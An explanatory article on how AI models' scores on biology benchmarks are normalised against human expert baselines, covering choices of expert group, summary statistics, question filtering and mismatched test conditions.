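# Normalising AI benchmark scores to expert baselines in biology: methods and pitfalls

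## What an expert-normalised score is and why evaluators use one

An expert-normalised score expresses an AI model's result on a test relative to human experts' results on the same test. Evaluators rely heavily on these scores in biology, where AI companies, government institutes and independent testers want to know how much a model could help a working scientist or someone planning to misuse the science. PhD-level experts answer most of the questions correctly on some biology tests and about one in five on others, so a raw percentage means little to a reader who doesn't know how well experts do on that test.

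Suppose a model scores 30% on one biology test and 60% on another, while experts average 15% on the first and 75% on the second. Relative to the experts, the model did better on the first test, even though its raw score there was lower. It got twice as many answers right as the experts did on the first test, but only four-fifths as many on the second. Averaging the raw scores hides this difference, because the model and the experts both average 45% across the two tests.

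Real results can have the same shape. Meta, in its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), gave one model's scores on a string of biology tests. They included 51.9% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers practical laboratory virology, and 90.3% on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. That is a gap of 38 points in favour of WMDP-Bio. But the expert figure that Meta cites for WMDP is about 60%, while the independent evaluator SecureBio puts the expert baseline on VCT at 21.6% in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Against those figures the model scored about 1.5 times as high as experts on WMDP-Bio and 2.4 times as high on VCT. (The WMDP figure comes from a subset of the questions, so the 1.5 is rough.)

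Expert scores also help evaluators set thresholds for concern. A company deciding whether a model needs extra safeguards can defend "as good as a specialist" more easily than an arbitrary 40%. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company recruited 12 PhD experts for a protocol test called TroubleshootingBench and used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. Expert baselines also correct for some of a test's quirks, because obscure wording or harsh marking lowers the experts' scores too.

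### The basic terms

A model's *raw score*, written *s*, is the share of a test's questions it gets right, or its mean mark where graders give partial credit. VCT has 322 questions, so a model that answers 161 correctly has a raw score of 50%. Models don't give the same answers every time, so evaluators usually run the test repeatedly and report the mean. SecureBio runs VCT at least ten times.

The *expert baseline*, *e*, is the single score used to represent the human experts. If five virologists score 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 40%, an evaluator could use their mean (23%) or their median (20%), and the choice changes every number computed from the baseline.

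*Chance level* is the score expected from random guessing. On a test of four-option questions with one right answer each, it is 25%. Many of the biology tests that evaluators now rely on instead require test-takers to select all the true statements from a list. These tests normally use *exact-match scoring*, which gives credit only for selecting every correct option and no incorrect one. If a question has ten statements and four are true, someone who selects only three of the four gets no credit, and neither does someone who selects all four plus a false one.

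Giving credit only when all ten statements are answered correctly makes a lucky guess very unlikely. Each statement can be ticked or left blank, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible answers, only one of which is correct. A person who flips a coin for each statement therefore succeeds about 0.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing on a four-option question. Telling test-takers that exactly four statements are true would raise the odds only to 1 in 210, or about 0.5%. Guessing succeeds more often on shorter lists. Four statements allow 16 possible answers, so coin-flipping works about 6% of the time. If the examiner instead gave credit for each of the ten statements separately, coin-flipping would score 50% on average.

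The expert score of 15% in the invented case could therefore be respectable on a test of ten-statement questions, but on a four-option test it would be worse than guessing. The first thing to check then would be the answer key.

Exact-match scoring also makes knowledgeable people score poorly. If an expert judges each statement correctly 86% of the time, and each mistake is independent of the others, the chance of getting all ten statements right is 0.86^10, or about 22%. At 95% accuracy per statement, the chance rises to about 60%. These figures happen to be close to the real VCT scores of the experts (21.6%) and of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (about 61%). This is only an illustration, since VCT's questions vary in length and real mistakes tend to cluster, but a modest difference in accuracy on single statements can produce a nearly threefold difference in the score.

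Scores on four-option multiple-choice tests can overstate how much people know. If a test-taker knows some of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, a score of 60% means knowing only about 47% of them, because guessing at the other 53% adds about 13 points.

The *ceiling*, *c*, is the highest score anyone could get. It is 100% if the answer key is perfect, but if the key is wrong on 5 questions out of 100, a flawless biologist scores 95%. The exact ceiling is often unknown. Anthropic's BioMysteryBench has 99 questions about real biological datasets, and The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* that no expert who tried them could solve 23 of these. If all 23 were unsolvable, the ceiling would be 77%. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on about 30% of its attempts at those questions, so at least some of them can be solved,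 and the ceiling is between 77% and 100%.

### The kinds of biology test

Knowledge questions are the oldest and simplest type. Examples include WMDP-Bio and World Class Biology, a set of 96 questions on very rare specialist knowledge. In World Class Biology, test-takers write their own answers instead of choosing from options, and graders check them against a list of what an answer must and must not contain, so the chance level is close to zero.

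Protocol troubleshooting is closer to laboratory work. The test-taker reads a procedure that has gone wrong and has to find the mistake. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from 52 protocols that scientists had personally used and that are not available online, with three questions on each. An older test of this type, ProtocolQA, began as multiple choice, and some labs later wrote open-response versions (Laurent et al., *LABBench2*, 2026). A "ProtocolQA score" can therefore come from either format, and the two have quite different chance levels.

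Sequence tasks involve DNA or protein sequences. The sequence section of *LABBench2* has 20 types of task with 20 variants each, generated largely by program from templates that a biologist wrote. SecureBio has a design task in which an AI agent must produce DNA fragments that join into a target sequence and that a commercial supplier could make.

In data analysis tasks, the model receives a dataset and must draw a conclusion from it. A typical BioMysteryBench task is to identify which organ a set of single-cell measurements came from, and only the final answer counts. A guess has some chance of being right because the number of organs is limited. OpenAI's BioBasicsBench, introduced in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026), has 100 tasks on interpreting raw results from routine experiments.

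Sivakumar and colleagues' *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tests long written protocol work. In each of its 149 tasks, the test-taker must modify a published protocol, and every task is taken from a change that scientists actually made. Graders use weighted rubrics, so the raw score is a mean mark, not a count of right answers. An answer that covers the two most important points can score higher than one that covers four trivial ones.

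Many tests fit more than one of these types. *K-Bench* (2026), for instance, covers the full mix of requests that users send to a scientific AI agent. Many tests also have no expert baseline, because getting specialists to take a test costs far more than running a model on it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used eight sets of biology tasks and had expert baselines for four.

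### A chart with humans at 100%

The practice is common well outside biology. Researchers who trained AI systems on Atari video games were already reporting human-normalised scores a decade ago. The best-known current example is a chart in the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). The chart follows 11 tests from 2012 to 2025. For each test and year, it shows the best model's score as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means 5% better than the baseline. One test, GPQA Diamond, covers science with PhD-level questions, but no test on the chart is specifically about biology.

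The chart shows roughly when the best models passed the human baseline on each test, and on which tests they were still below it at the end of 2025. One of those was OSWorld, a test of operating a computer. The best model scored 66.3% and humans scored 72.35%, according to Stanford HAI's web page *Technical Performance* (2026), so the model reached 92% of the human baseline.

Without numbers like those, the chart is easy to misread. Stanford HAI writes that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering test, went from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025, which a reader could take to mean that models now solve nearly every task. But the same chapter gives raw scores of about 76% and 77% for two leading models of late 2025. The figures are consistent if the first pair are percentages of the human baseline, which is what the chart shows, but the sentence doesn't make that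 clear.

Scores above the 100% line are also hard to compare. On a test where humans score 90%, a perfect model reaches 111%. On VCT, where the human baseline is 21.6%, a perfect model would reach 463%, and GPT-6.2 Astra already scores about 282%, far above the top of a chart whose axis ends at 120%. A line that flattens just above 100% may mean that models stopped improving, or that they were already answering almost every question correctly. Readers also can't tell who the humans were, because "human baseline" can mean ordinary adults on a reading test and doctoral scientists on GPQA Diamond. And since Stanford HAI picks the best model separately for each test, the chart doesn't show that any one system beats people on every test.

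Biology evaluators make the same sort of comparison, usually with a named group of experts. SecureBio runs a public dashboard that compares models from nine companies with expert baselines. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, plots its results against baselines of 38% for biology questions and 48% for chemistry. It also reports that models now exceed the expert baseline on open-ended questions in the two fields by "up to 60%". With a baseline of 38%, that could mean a raw score of about 61% if the increase is relative, or 98% if it is in percentage points. Giving the raw score and the baseline next to the comparison avoids this ambiguity.

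### What every conversion needs

A conversion can use four numbers: the model's score, the expert figure, the floor and the ceiling. The plain ratio *s*/*e* uses only the first two. It leaves out the ceiling and treats the floor as zero, which distorts the result only slightly on a ten-statement test but considerably on a four-option one. An evaluator still needs to know all four numbers to judge whether one can safely be left out.

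Test-makers don't always report the reference scores needed for normalisation. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) lists 46 good practices for building AI tests, and three of these are to report the metric's floor and ceiling, the human performance level and the random performance level. The floor and the random level can differ. On a four-option test the lowest possible score is 0%, but a model that scores 25% has done no better than random guessing. Chance level is therefore the more useful floor for comparisons with experts.

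Expert normalisation assumes that the model and the experts took the same test, with the same questions, format and marking rule. On the tests that required picking out all the true statements, Zhang and colleagues used the same format for experts and models. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

It is harder to give experts and models the same questions, because specialists are expensive and no one specialises in everything. SecureBio notes that its experts often answer only part of a test, while the model answers all of it. When SecureBio assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on World Class Biology, the model's score on the full set of questions was higher than every expert's but one, and that expert had answered only two questions.

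## Choosing the experts and the number that stands for them

To build an expert baseline, researchers have to decide who counts as an expert, recruit enough of them, divide the questions among them and reduce their results to one number. Published reports often give only that number, but any of these steps can change it enough to affect whether a model scores above or below the experts.

### Who counts as an expert

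The protein-design test in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* shows how much the entry requirements matter. It measures whether AI agents can use specialised biology software. For the human comparison, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) recruited 11 researchers. All had a PhD or at least five years of equivalent experience and could use Python and the Unix command line. Seven also had hands-on experience with protein-design tools.

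In one task, participants had to redesign a protein with ProteinMPNN, a program that proposes amino-acid sequences to fit a given structure. The seven people with hands-on experience averaged 0.94 out of 1, the other four averaged 0.72, and the whole group averaged 0.86. Claude Sonnet 4 also averaged 0.86. An evaluator could therefore truthfully report that the model was level with experts, about 9% below them or about 19% above them. (An average over four people is very uncertain, but the choice of group would matter even with larger numbers.)

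The right comparison group depends on the claim. The seven experienced users are the better baseline for claims that a model could stand in for the specialist a laboratory would normally ask to do this job, while the other four suit comparisons with a capable biologist who has to pick up an unfamiliar tool. The pooled figure of 0.86 describes neither group, and it depends on how many of each happened to sign up. If four experienced users and seven newcomers had signed up, and each group had performed as it did here, the pooled baseline would have been 0.80 and Claude Sonnet 4 would have been ahead.

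Another SecureBio test, ABC-Bench, needed people who could handle both biology and code. Its three tasks are designing DNA fragments that join into a target sequence, disguising DNA from the software that suppliers use to screen orders, and programming a liquid-handling laboratory robot. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) required a PhD in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. They also asked for at least one year of molecular biology or cloning work and two years of Python, and they checked CVs.

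The team paid $200 for each finished task and allowed up to five hours, so someone who used all the time earned $40 an hour. Participants spent 175 hours in total, close to the full five hours per submission. After discarding two incomplete submissions, the team had results from 12 people on the fragment task, 13 on the screening task and 9 on the robot task.

These well-qualified people did badly, with mean scores of 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20. Some made mistakes in the biology and others in the programming, despite the Python requirement. Payment depended on reasonable effort, so a perfect answer earned no more than a fair one. Liu and colleagues suspect that feedback on each person's first task before they started the next could have improved the results. They also point out that the field has no agreed definition of an expert, and that a different group would have scored differently.

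Evaluators need to set any rule for excluding people before the scores come in. If they drop people who scored close to zero, on the assumption that those people weren't real experts, they are using the test to choose the experts and then using the experts to calibrate the test. This raises the baseline and makes it unclear whom it represents.

The word "expert" can also cover a wider range of people than readers expect. *SciPredict* (2026) tests whether language models can predict the outcomes of experiments. In its human baseline group, 74.4% had doctorates, 17.9% had master's degrees and 7.7% had only bachelor's degrees, which would fit a group of 39 people. About half specialised in biology and the rest in chemistry or physics. This mix may suit the purpose, since a technician with ten years at the bench could well predict an experiment better than a new PhD. But a reader who sees "expert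 baseline" on a chart will probably assume that everyone in the group had a doctorate.

*SciPredict* recruited its baseline group separately from the experts who built the test, and matched people to questions in their own specialities. Both precautions are useful, but the first is easy to overlook when specialists are scarce. Someone who has written or reviewed a question already knows the answer, and even a colleague who has heard about it has an advantage. Zhang and colleagues also used experts who hadn't seen the questions before.

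### How many experts, and which questions each one answers

In a report, "24 experts" may mean that all 24 people answered every question, or that three people answered each one. The second arrangement is common, and it makes the baseline for a particular question or task depend on very few people. Even before calculating the resulting sampling error, a reader should know both how many experts took part and how many answered each question.

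Dividing up the questions also changes what the baseline means. SecureBio often gives each expert an expertise-matched subset of questions, drawn from that person's own field. This is fairer than asking an influenza specialist to troubleshoot work on poxviruses, and it probably raises the scores, but it makes the baseline a composite of different specialists' results. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), which covers laboratory work with several families of dangerous virus, the usual expert figure of 31% comes from specialists answering questions in their own areas. A single virologist who answered all 100 questions would probably do worse. A model that scores 31% on the full set therefore matches the specialists' accuracy across a wider range of topics than any of them had to cover.

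Matched subsets also make the expert baseline depend on how scores are combined, because experts answer different numbers of questions. Suppose one expert gets 8 out of 40 right, another gets 4 out of 20 and a third gets 2 out of 2. Their scores are 20%, 20% and 100%, so the mean is about 47% and the median is 20%. Pooling all the answers gives 14 out of 62, or about 23%.

All three figures are correct, and a model that scores 35% would be above two of them and below the other. Pooling the answers gives more weight to people who answered more questions, while averaging the individual scores gives the third expert's two answers as much influence as the first expert's forty. For most purposes the pooled figure is safer when the subsets differ this much in size. An evaluator could also calculate the experts' accuracy on each question and then average across questions, which stops questions with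 many respondents from dominating.

### What each statistic measures

After scoring the experts, an evaluator still has to choose a statistic to represent them. To see how the options differ, suppose five equally able experts all answer the same 50 four-option questions. Each expert has a 40% chance of getting any question right, independently of the others, and wrong answers are spread evenly across the three wrong options. The table shows roughly what an evaluator would find on average.

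| Baseline | What it measures | Result for this panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average of the experts' scores | 40% |
| Median | The score of the expert in the middle | 40% |
| 80th percentile | The score of a strong member of the group | 44% |
| Best individual | The highest score that anyone achieved | 48% |
| Consensus by vote | How well the group does if it submits its most popular answer | 51% |
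| Any-of-five | The share of questions that at least one expert got right | 92% |

Each expert misses a question 60% of the time, so all five miss it 0.6^5 = 7.8% of the time, and at least one gets it right the other 92.2%, which is the any-of-five figure. The voting figure assumes that the group breaks ties at random. It is above 40% because correct answers all go to one option, while wrong answers are split among three. All five experts are equally good, so the best individual's score of 48% is above 40% only through luck.

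A model that scored 60% on this test would have 1.5 times the mean expert score but only about two-thirds of the any-of-five score. Both comparisons are valid, but calling both "expert level" causes problems because they measure different things. The mean is suited to comparing the model with an expert picked at random, and the any-of-five score is suited to judging whether the model can replace the combined knowledge of a whole team.

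### Means and medians when experts disagree

The mean and median agree in the invented panel because the experts are all alike. The experts in ABC-Bench are not, and on its fragment-design task their mean and median scores are very different. Liu and colleagues report that every model they tested beat the median expert on all three tasks, but the dashed line on their chart marks the mean expert score.

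The paper doesn't list the individual experts' scores for that task, but we can estimate them from its table of expert percentiles. The model Kimi K2.5 scored 0.75 and placed at the 58th percentile, so it beat 7 of the 12 experts. Qwen3.5 scored 0.76 and placed at the 92nd, so it beat 11 of them. Four experts must therefore have scored about 0.75. The remaining expert must have had a perfect score, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.00 and placed only at the 92nd percentile.

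These five people account for about 4 points between them. A mean of 0.33 across 12 people also comes to about 4 points in total, which leaves almost nothing for the other seven. So seven of the 12 experts scored roughly zero, and the median was roughly zero too. (The published standard error of 0.12 is also what this set of scores would produce.)

On this task, any model that earned a reasonable amount of partial credit would have beaten the median expert. The mean of 0.33 is a more demanding comparison, but it doesn't describe a typical expert either, since nobody scored near it. The participants seem to have split into people who largely solved the problem and people who made no progress. It would be more informative to report the model's score alongside the fact that 5 of 12 experts scored about 0.75 or higher.

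Even a baseline with partial credit can hide this kind of difference. On ABLE's ProteinMPNN task, Claude Sonnet 4 and the experts had the same mean score, 0.86. But Cai and colleagues also found that the experts got perfect scores slightly more often, about 50% of the time compared with 40% for the model. Someone who needs a fully correct design might care more about that difference than about the equal means.

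### Percentiles and consensus answers

An expert percentile ranks the model among the experts who took the test, so it doesn't require choosing a typical expert. It works best with a large group. On the fragment-design task, two models whose scores differed by 0.01 landed at the 58th and 92nd percentiles because four experts happened to score between them.

A model can also have a high ratio to the expert mean but only a modest percentile among the experts. On ABC-Bench's screening task, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.39, about 1.8 times the expert mean of 0.22, but it beat only 7 of the 13 experts. The weakest experts' low scores had pulled the mean down.

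Percentiles stop being useful for comparing models once the models outscore every expert. SecureBio found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, outperformed every expert who had taken it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, but its percentile among the same experts can't be any higher.

Evaluators can also use a chosen percentile of the experts' scores as the baseline. OpenAI set its TroubleshootingBench threshold at the 80th percentile of 12 experts, which is close to the third-best person's score. This suits a company that wants to know when a model has become as useful as a strong specialist. Zhang and colleagues similarly charted the mean of the top half of each group alongside the overall mean.

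OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports published with its new models, have also used consensus baselines. For an open-response version of ProtocolQA, the 2025 cards gave a median expert score of 42% and a consensus score of 54%. For a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, they gave 63% for the expert at the 80th percentile and 80% for the consensus. A model that scored 48% on ProtocolQA would do better than the typical expert but worse than the experts working together, so a full summary would need to mention both baselines.

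A consensus baseline is a reasonable stand-in for a laboratory where people check one another's work. It isn't always higher than the individual scores, because a misconception shared by most experts becomes the consensus answer. Seth Donoughe, who directed SecureBio's AI group, writes in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that scientists tend to overestimate how much they agree, even on supposedly uncontroversial topics. Where that is true, a consensus figure will depend heavily on how the evaluator handles split votes, so a report should describe the rule.

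### Best attempts and any-of-several

Some evaluators compare models with the best human result they could get. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this in *TasteVal* for eight AI research tasks, and the method would work just as well in biology. They recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience, many from leading AI companies and universities, and had at least two attempt each task. They paid each person to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before starting. The baseline for each task was the best human attempt.

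This is a strict standard because it compares the best human attempt with the model's average over six runs, which lets the humans, but not the model, benefit from a lucky attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 still beat it, reaching comparable results with less than half the computing time for experiments. That is stronger evidence of expert-level ability than beating the experts' mean would be. The drawback is that the baseline depends on how many experts attempt each task. With only two, the better attempt may be unremarkable, and adding a third expert can only raise the baseline or leave it unchanged.

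Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) uses a looser kind of pooling. Anthropic asked up to five experts to try each question and counted it as "human-solvable" if at least one got it right. In April 2026, 76 of the 99 questions met that standard. Anthropic had also rechecked the questions nobody solved and removed four faulty ones.

Individual experts may have scored much lower than the 77% suggested by 76 out of 99. If five people tried every question, their average score could range from about 15%, if only one of them solved each of the 76, to 77%, if they all solved the same 76. Under the independence assumption of the invented panel, an individual success rate of about 25% would be enough to produce the result. The true average is probably somewhere between the extremes, because some questions are easier than others for everyone.

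The comparison with Claude mixes two kinds of score. According to The Decoder, Claude Mythos Preview was right 82.6% of the time on the human-solvable questions and 29.6% of the time on the other 23, or about 70% over the whole test. That figure is an average over five attempts per question, whereas the panel's 77% counts a question as solved if any one person solved it. An evaluator could make the scores comparable by crediting the model with every question it solved at least once in five attempts, which would raise its score, or by averaging the individual experts' success rates, which would very likely lower the humans' score.

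The label "human-solvable" also depends on the size of the panel. The Decoder notes that a larger or different group might have solved some of the remaining 23 questions. In the invented panel, going from five experts to ten would raise the share of questions that at least one expert can answer from 92% to more than 99%, with no change in what each expert knows.

### When experts' answers decide which questions stay in

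Splitting a test by what experts could solve also raises the experts' scores on the questions that are kept. The best-known case is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. At least four figures for expert performance on it are in use.

For GPQA (2023), Rein and colleagues had people who held or were pursuing PhDs answer questions in their own fields. These experts got 65% right, or 74% after the team discounted clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards. The team then selected 198 questions, called Diamond, for which the experts agreed with the answer key and most skilled non-experts got the answer wrong. The same experts scored about 81% on Diamond. In 2024, OpenAI recruited its own PhD-level experts, who scored just under 70% on Diamond.

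Keeping only the questions that experts answer correctly can raise the expert baseline. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, which an expert gets right 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which an expert gets right 40% of the time. Experts score 65% overall. If two experts try each question and only the questions both get right are kept, on average about 40 easy questions (50 × 0.9 × 0.9) and 8 hard ones (50 × 0.4 × 0.4) remain. New experts will score about 82% on the shortened test because most of the hard questions are gone. The two original experts will score 100% because every question either of them got wrong has been removed.

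Using experts' answers to decide which questions to keep raises the expert score in two ways. It makes the test easier for any expert, and it further inflates the score of the experts whose answers were used. Testing a fresh group removes only the second effect, which probably explains part of the drop from 81% to 70% on Diamond. OpenAI's recruits may also have been less able or less motivated. The original score was 81% rather than 100% because Rein and colleagues counted an expert as agreeing with the key if that person first answered wrongly but then saw the mistake. Requiring non-experts to fail tends to lower expert scores, because it removes questions that were easy for everyone.

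A model that scores 90% on Diamond achieves 1.11 times the expert baseline if that baseline is 81%, or 1.29 times if it is 70%. The 70% figure, which comes from fresh experts, is better for this purpose. The original 65% and 74% were measured on a different set of questions, so they are not suitable baselines for Diamond scores.

Removing questions that no expert can answer often makes a test more reliable, because the answer key may be wrong for those questions. But the evaluator then needs to test a new group of experts on the questions that remain.

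### Four SecureBio figures in one report

These distinctions matter most when one document quotes baselines from several tests, as Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does for Beam, the company's first open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). The report gives an expert baseline for each of four SecureBio tests, including the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), which covers routine laboratory methods.

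| Test | Expert figure | How Reflection describes it |
|---|---|---|
| MBCT, 200 questions | 33% | Exceeds the median score of experts who answered matched subsets |
| HPCT, 100 questions | 31% | Exceeds the median score of experts who answered matched subsets |
| World Class Biology, 96 questions | 14% | Exceeds the mean score of PhD-level biologists |
| VCT, 107 text-only questions | 21.1% | The accuracy of experts on these questions |

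Reflection then reports the gap between Beam's score and each of these figures the same way, in percentage points, although the figures are different statistics. The MBCT and HPCT figures are medians, the World Class Biology figure is a mean, and the VCT figure is an accuracy that could be a mean of individual scores or a pooled result.

A score that "exceeds" the median only sets an upper limit on it, so the median itself could be 32% or 25%. If it were 25% on MBCT, a model that scored 50% would have twice the expert baseline instead of 1.5 times. Small differences also have a large effect on World Class Biology because the baseline is so low. Changing the expert mean from 14% to 12% would raise every model's ratio to the experts by a sixth.

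There is some evidence that the MBCT and HPCT limits are close to the real figures. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at SecureBio, give expert scores of 32.5% on MBCT and 31.0% on HPCT. These appear to be means, since the paper's charts show mean scores. The mean and median may be nearly equal on these two tests, as they would be if the experts' scores were spread evenly around the middle, or one of the two documents may have the wrong label. It's impossible to tell which without the individual scores.

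On World Class Biology, the mean and the median could be further apart. One expert beat GPT-5.5 after answering only two questions. If the mean of the experts' individual scores includes that person, their result raises the mean but would hardly change the median. A baseline built like those for MBCT and HPCT might then be well below 14%, and every model would look better against it.

The VCT figure is harder to interpret for a different reason: the test exists in several versions. Reflection used the text-only part of a new edition with 279 questions, while the older edition had 322. The expert figures of 22.2% in Zhang and colleagues and 21.6% in SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra don't refer to that subset. These two figures are so close that confusing them would barely change the result. It's still worth checking which questions a baseline covers, because experts may find questions with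 images harder or easier than those without.

SecureBio could settle most of this by publishing an anonymous list of expert scores for each test, with the number of questions each expert answered. Anyone could then calculate a mean, median or percentile in the same way for all four tests. The lists would be short and reveal nothing about the questions.

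## Giving experts and models the same test

Comparisons between people and AI systems have caused problems before when the two didn't take quite the same test. By the early 2020s, AI systems had outscored humans on several tests of language understanding, and some people called them superhuman. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined where those human scores came from.

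One popular test, SuperGLUE, had ten tasks, and the best systems beat people on six of them. On almost all the tasks, though, the systems answered every question while people answered only a sample. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the test, and scored 89.0%. The best of five leading systems scored 92.4%. With so small a sample, luck in which questions came up could easily move the human score by 3 points, so the gap was weak evidence that the system was better.

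The people who took a reading task called ReCoRD earned an average of $3.60 an hour, which gave them little incentive to read carefully. Some of the answer keys also contained mistakes, which a system trained on similar questions can learn to reproduce but a person new to the test can't. Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that nobody had shown that the systems were superhuman or that people were still ahead.

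### The conditions that have to match

The same problems can arise in biology. The table lists seven conditions to check before comparing a model with experts.

| Condition | Typical mismatch | Side it favours | How to spot it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Experts answer questions in their own field; the model answers all of them | Either, depending on which questions the experts get | Different question counts, or a mention of "matched subsets" |
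| Answer format | One side picks from a list; the other writes its own answer | The side with the easier format | A baseline from an earlier version of the test |
| Time | Experts have a few minutes per question | The model | The time limit, and the time experts actually spent |
| Tools and web access | Only one side can search the web or run code | The side with the tools | The model's tool list and the experts' rules |
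| Attempts | The model's best of several tries against each expert's only try | The model | Labels such as "pass@3" or "best-of-N" |
| Grader | Software marks the model; people mark the experts | The side with the more lenient grader | Who or what marked each set of answers |
| Incentive | Experts get low or flat pay; engineers spend weeks tuning the model's prompts | The model | Pay rates and bonuses for good scores |

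If a mismatch favours the experts and the model still scores higher, the model's lead is probably real, although its size is uncertain. For example, Reflection gave Beam no tools on SecureBio's four knowledge tests, while the experts Zhang and colleagues tested on some of the same material could search the web. Beam still scored well above the expert figures.

### Experts who answer only part of the test

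Giving experts only the questions in their own field can bias the human score, whereas a random sample of questions, like the one for BoolQ, only makes it noisier. Suppose a test has 50 questions on cell culture and 50 harder ones on poxviruses. Three cell-culture specialists and one poxvirus specialist each answer the 50 questions in their field. A model answers all 100 and does exactly as well as the specialists in each field.

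| Test-taker | Cell culture | Poxviruses | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cell-culture specialist | 40% | not taken | 40% |
| Poxvirus specialist | not taken | 20% | 20% |
| Mean of the four experts | | | 35% |
| Model | 40% | 20% | 30% |

The model appears to reach only 86% of the expert baseline because the easier field has three-quarters of the weight in the experts' mean but only half in the model's score. With three poxvirus specialists and one cell-culture specialist, the expert mean would be 25%, and the same model would appear to reach 120% of the baseline.

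The evaluator can fix this by scoring the model on each expert's subset of questions and averaging the scores. In the example, the model scores 40% on each of the three cell-culture specialists' subsets and 20% on the poxvirus specialist's, so its mean is 35%, the same as the experts'. The evaluator needs a record of which questions each expert saw, but doesn't need to run the model again.

Averaging the experts' accuracy question by question also works here, giving 30% for both experts and models, but it requires each question to have an answer from at least one expert. Outsiders can't make either correction from overall scores. They could approximate them if evaluators published expert and model results for each field.

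The same bias appears if experts can skip questions they find hard, and there it always favours the experts.

Reflection compared Beam with experts on the same questions for VCT but not for HPCT, where the specialists answered only their own subsets of the questions. Beam scored 61% on HPCT, 30 points above the expert figure, a gap probably too large for the mix of questions to explain.

### Changing the answer format

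ProtocolQA shows how changing a test's format affects its baseline. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions so that test-takers had to describe the fix themselves (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

The human score from the multiple-choice version was not a fair baseline for the written-answer version. People who see a list of options can recognise the right fix, rule out the others or guess, and correcting for guessing would remove only the last of these advantages. Comparing models' written answers with the old human score would have made the models look worse than they were. OpenAI instead gave the written-answer version to 19 PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42% and their consensus score was 54%.

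It's hard to say how much difference the format makes by itself. Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on *LABBench2* than on the test it replaced, but the new tasks are also more realistic, and many require the model to find the right document first.

Written answers can also give models an advantage. The protocol questions in *LABBench2* require a single error because models tend to suggest several. Without that limit, a model that lists six possible errors might get credit for including the right one, while a scientist who gives one wrong answer gets none.

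Comparisons on VCT have the opposite problem to those on ProtocolQA if models take an easier version of the test than experts. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that OpenAI's report on o3 used a version of VCT with one correct option per question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59% on that version. In SecureBio's select-all format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

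Experts score about 22% in that format. Dividing the 59% that o3 and o1 each scored by that figure would put both models at 2.7 times the expert baseline. The matched comparison gives 2.0 for o3 and 1.6 for o1, so the mismatch exaggerates the models' lead and hides o3's improvement over o1. OpenAI later reported an average human score of 40% for a multiple-choice set of SecureBio's virology questions. If that average applies to the version o3 took, the matched ratio in the easier format is only about 1.5.

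### Different instructions and scoring rules

Matching test conditions for experts and models is harder on agentic tasks, in which a model uses software over many steps, than on question-and-answer tests. On ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues gave the experts an earlier version of the instructions with more hints about the biology and the method, which should have helped them. Liu and colleagues also corrected simple syntax errors, such as bad indentation, in the experts' code.

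Other differences favoured the models. The experts had to write a program to design DNA fragments, although a biologist would more naturally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand. For the robot task, the models could test their scripts in a simulator, which the experts' instructions didn't mention. One difference would have favoured the experts, who could read the assembly kit's manual online. The models' web tool couldn't retrieve it, so Liu and colleagues gave the models a copy.

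Readers can't tell from the published scores whether these differences cancel out. But the benchmark's software can still run the experts' version of the instructions, so an evaluator could give a model both versions and see how much its score changes.

The scoring rule matters even more if someone borrows the ABC-Bench baseline for another report. Liu and colleagues gave partial credit on the fragment-design task, and the experts averaged 0.33. Reflection used a pass-or-fail rule on the same task, and Beam passed 82% of its attempts. Dividing 0.82 by 0.33 gives a ratio of about 2.5. But only one of the 12 experts had a perfect score, so under a pass-or-fail rule the expert baseline would be about 8% and Beam's ratio would be about 10.

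Beam's 82% score depends on how attempts are counted. Beam passed 23 of the 28 attempts it completed, and Reflection excluded two more that ran out of time. Counting those two as failures would lower the score to 77%, while counting a target as solved if any of three attempts succeeded would raise it to 100%. Each expert had one submission, so the single-attempt score is the fairer comparison.

### Refusals

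AI companies train models to refuse requests that could help someone cause harm, and biology test questions can look like such requests. If an evaluator scores a refusal as a wrong answer, the result understates the model's ability. Leaving refusals out avoids this, but then the experts' score covers questions that the model's score doesn't.

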